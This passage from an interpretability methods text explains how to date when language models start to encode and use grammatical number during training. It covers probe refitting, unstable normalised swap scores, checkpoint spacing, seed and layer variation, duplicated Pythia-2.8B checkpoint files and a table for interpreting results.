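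### A fixed direction or a new one?

To find out whether a checkpoint uses number at all, the researcher should refit the direction at that checkpoint, because a fixed direction can miss number that the model encodes differently at another stage of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this effect on their recall task while a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model received further training with rewards for programming. A probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while probes refitted along the way fell only to 79.2%. The fixed probe therefore made the loss of decodable information look about twice as large as it was.

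A direction from the final model is useful for the narrower purpose of finding when the model began to use its final encoding. If a refitted direction works at step 1,000 and the final direction doesn't, the model already uses grammatical number by then but encodes it differently than the final model does.

At early checkpoints, grammatical number may be weakly encoded, so the refitted direction may be noisy. The measured effect could then grow during training just because the probe finds a better direction. To check this, the researcher can fit two directions on separate halves of the training sentences and compute their cosine similarity.

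This cosine also estimates the share of the true effect that a swap along either fitted direction would capture, if the noise in the two halves is independent and the model encodes and reads number along one direction. If the cosine is 0.5, each fitted direction has a cosine of about √0.5 with the true one, and the swap captures the square of that, about half the effect. A rise in the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 between two checkpoints could therefore nearly double the measured effect without any change in how much the model uses number.

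### When states and confidence grow

A swap adjusts to growing hidden states, unlike a push of fixed length, but its effect can still grow because the model's output usually becomes more confident during training. Suppose all the output scores double between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. A swap that shifted the log odds by 0.5 now shifts them by 1.0, although grammatical number has the same role in the computation. Changing the subject in the text and making random edits also have twice their earlier effect, so comparing the swap with either would show that only confidence had grown.

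To date when a model begins to use syntax, one need only show that the effect has the right sign and exceeds the controls at the same checkpoint. Claims about how much that use grows, such as that the model relies on grammatical number twice as much at step 10,000 as at step 2,000, require a common scale for comparing effects across checkpoints.

### Dividing by a preference near zero

The swap score that Yao and colleagues use offers such a scale. It divides the effect of the swap, *G*(base) − *G*(swapped), by the effect of changing the subject in the text, *G*(base) − *G*(source). The agreement gap *G* is an average over singular and plural base sentences, so a fixed preference for "is" cancels out. At a checkpoint that always prefers "is", *G* can therefore be close to zero for both base and source, which leaves almost nothing to divide by. The numbers below are invented:

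| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *G*(base) | 0.02 | 3.20 |
| *G*(source) | −0.02 | −3.20 |
| *G*(swapped) | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Effect of the swap | 0.03 | 3.20 |
| Effect of changing the text | 0.04 | 6.40 |
| Normalised score | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Normalised score if the swap's effect is off by 0.05 either way | −0.50 to 2.00 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The effect of the swap grows more than a hundredfold, but the normalised score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A curve of normalised scores would suggest that the model relied on this direction most before it had learned agreement. The early score is also almost meaningless, since an error of 0.05 in the swap's effect could put it anywhere between −0.50 and 2.00. If an error of the same size in the denominator changed the effect of changing the text from 0.04 to −0.01, the score would be −3.

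The necessity score has the same problem because it divides by *G*(base). The unnormalised effect is therefore better for dating an onset. The normalised score becomes useful once the effect of changing the text is much larger than its uncertainty, perhaps ten times as large.

### Repeating the test over seeds

Refitting a probe with several random seeds shows how much the probe varies, but not how much the date would vary if someone trained the model again. Measuring that variation requires separate training runs, such as the ten public runs of Pythia-410M.

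For each run separately, the researcher should identify the step at which syntactic information becomes decodable and the step at which the model begins to use it, then calculate the lag between them. Averaging the curves first can hide how quickly each run changes. If ten models each begin to use grammatical number abruptly but at different steps, their average curve rises gradually.

### How checkpoint spacing limits a lag

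An onset can lie anywhere between the last checkpoint that fails the criterion and the first that meets it. Suppose number becomes decodable between steps 256 and 512, and the swap begins to work between steps 512 and 1,000. The lag could be anything from 0 to 744 steps. Using the geometric mean of each interval as the onset gives steps 362 and 716, for an estimated lag of 354 steps. If both onsets fell in the same interval, their order couldn't be determined.

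Wang and colleagues treat onsets as simultaneous if they differ by less than a factor of √2, but this rule doesn't prevent this mistake. Recorded onsets in neighbouring intervals differ by a factor of about two, so the rule would put them in order even if the true lag were almost zero. Requiring a whole interval between them is safer. If number became decodable between steps 128 and 256 and the swap began to work between steps 512 and 1,000, the lag would be at least 256 steps.

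Denser checkpoints narrow the range of steps in which a change could have occurred. Dahiya and Blondin's *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (2026) provides a retrained Pythia-160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000. The original checkpoints were too widely spaced to locate the dip in accuracy on their name task, but in the new run accuracy is lowest at step 2,850. The same run could also be used to date a lag in agreement to within about 50 steps either way. That date might not apply to the original model, because the two runs' losses still differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, though by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards.

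Averaging over layers can also give a misleading onset date. Wang and colleagues could date the onset for word-frequency probes in 14 layers of Pythia-1B. The probes improved fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of those layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The average onset falls between these two intervals, when at most one layer's probe was improving fastest.

The result also depends on how the onset is defined. In Pythia-410M, the first peak of Concept Energy came before the onset of decodability in 11 of 12 tasks. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that step came first in only four. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the curves. Xun fixed the thresholds and decision rules in advance, and the results left both hypotheses about a single onset undecided.

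### Duplicated weights in Pythia-2.8B

All these dates assume that each file contains the weights from the step on its label. Xun found that some public Pythia-2.8B files labelled as different steps contain identical weights. The check that revealed this computes a content hash, a short code derived from the stored weights, for each checkpoint and requires every checkpoint in a run to have a different one. The files that Xun used for the other five model sizes passed the check.

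Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the fault through five public releases. Each has a standard version and one labelled "deduplicated", meaning that its training text should contain no near-duplicates. Li's attempts to reproduce the training suggest, though not conclusively, that the current deduplicated model was in fact trained on the standard text. The table lists only faults in the stored weights:

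| Release | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No fault found | No fault found |
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of an earlier release's final one | Same fault |
| 4 | Every checkpoint has the same weights | No fault found |
| 5 | Single-file weights are the same at every step; split files are copies of the deduplicated model's at the same step | No fault found |

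With the repeated weights, a researcher would find syntax both decodable and used at "step 0", and the curves would stay flat after that. The split files in the fifth release are harder to detect because they differ from step to step. They would pass a check for duplicates within one run and produce normal-looking curves for the wrong model. Comparing hashes between the standard and deduplicated versions would detect them. Li reports that EleutherAI, the organisation behind Pythia, is fixing the files.

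A researcher should also record which release each checkpoint comes from. According to the model card for *Pythia-6.9B*, EleutherAI retrained the suite to correct differences in training settings, and the older models are still available. Mixing checkpoints from the two versions would combine separate training runs in one curve.

### What each result allows one to conclude

In the table below, "decodable" means the probe beats its baselines. "Effect" means the intervention shifts the verbs in the predicted direction more than the controls do. "Correct" means the model chooses the right verbs more often than the shortcuts would. If grammatical number isn't decodable, a probe provides no useful direction, so the intervention has to use a whole-state swap or a direction from DAS.

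| Decodable | Effect | Correct | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the checkpoint encodes or uses the subject's number, though a nonlinear code is possible. |
| Yes | No | No | The number is available, but there is no evidence of use at the layer and position tested. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The checkpoint uses the number, but too weakly to overcome its other preferences. |
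| Yes | Yes | Yes | The checkpoint uses the number and its output reflects it. This is evidence of syntax if swapping the other nouns has much less effect. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The output depends on the subject's number, but the test missed how. The model may use another direction, layer or position. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model probably uses a code that the linear probe misses. If only DAS shows an effect, the intervention may have created it. |
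| No | Yes | No | If a whole-state swap has no effect, the result is probably an artefact of DAS. If it does have one, the model may use a nonlinear code too weakly to choose the right verb. |
| No | No | Yes | The probe and the intervention probably missed the relevant layer or position, or the sentences allow another shortcut. |
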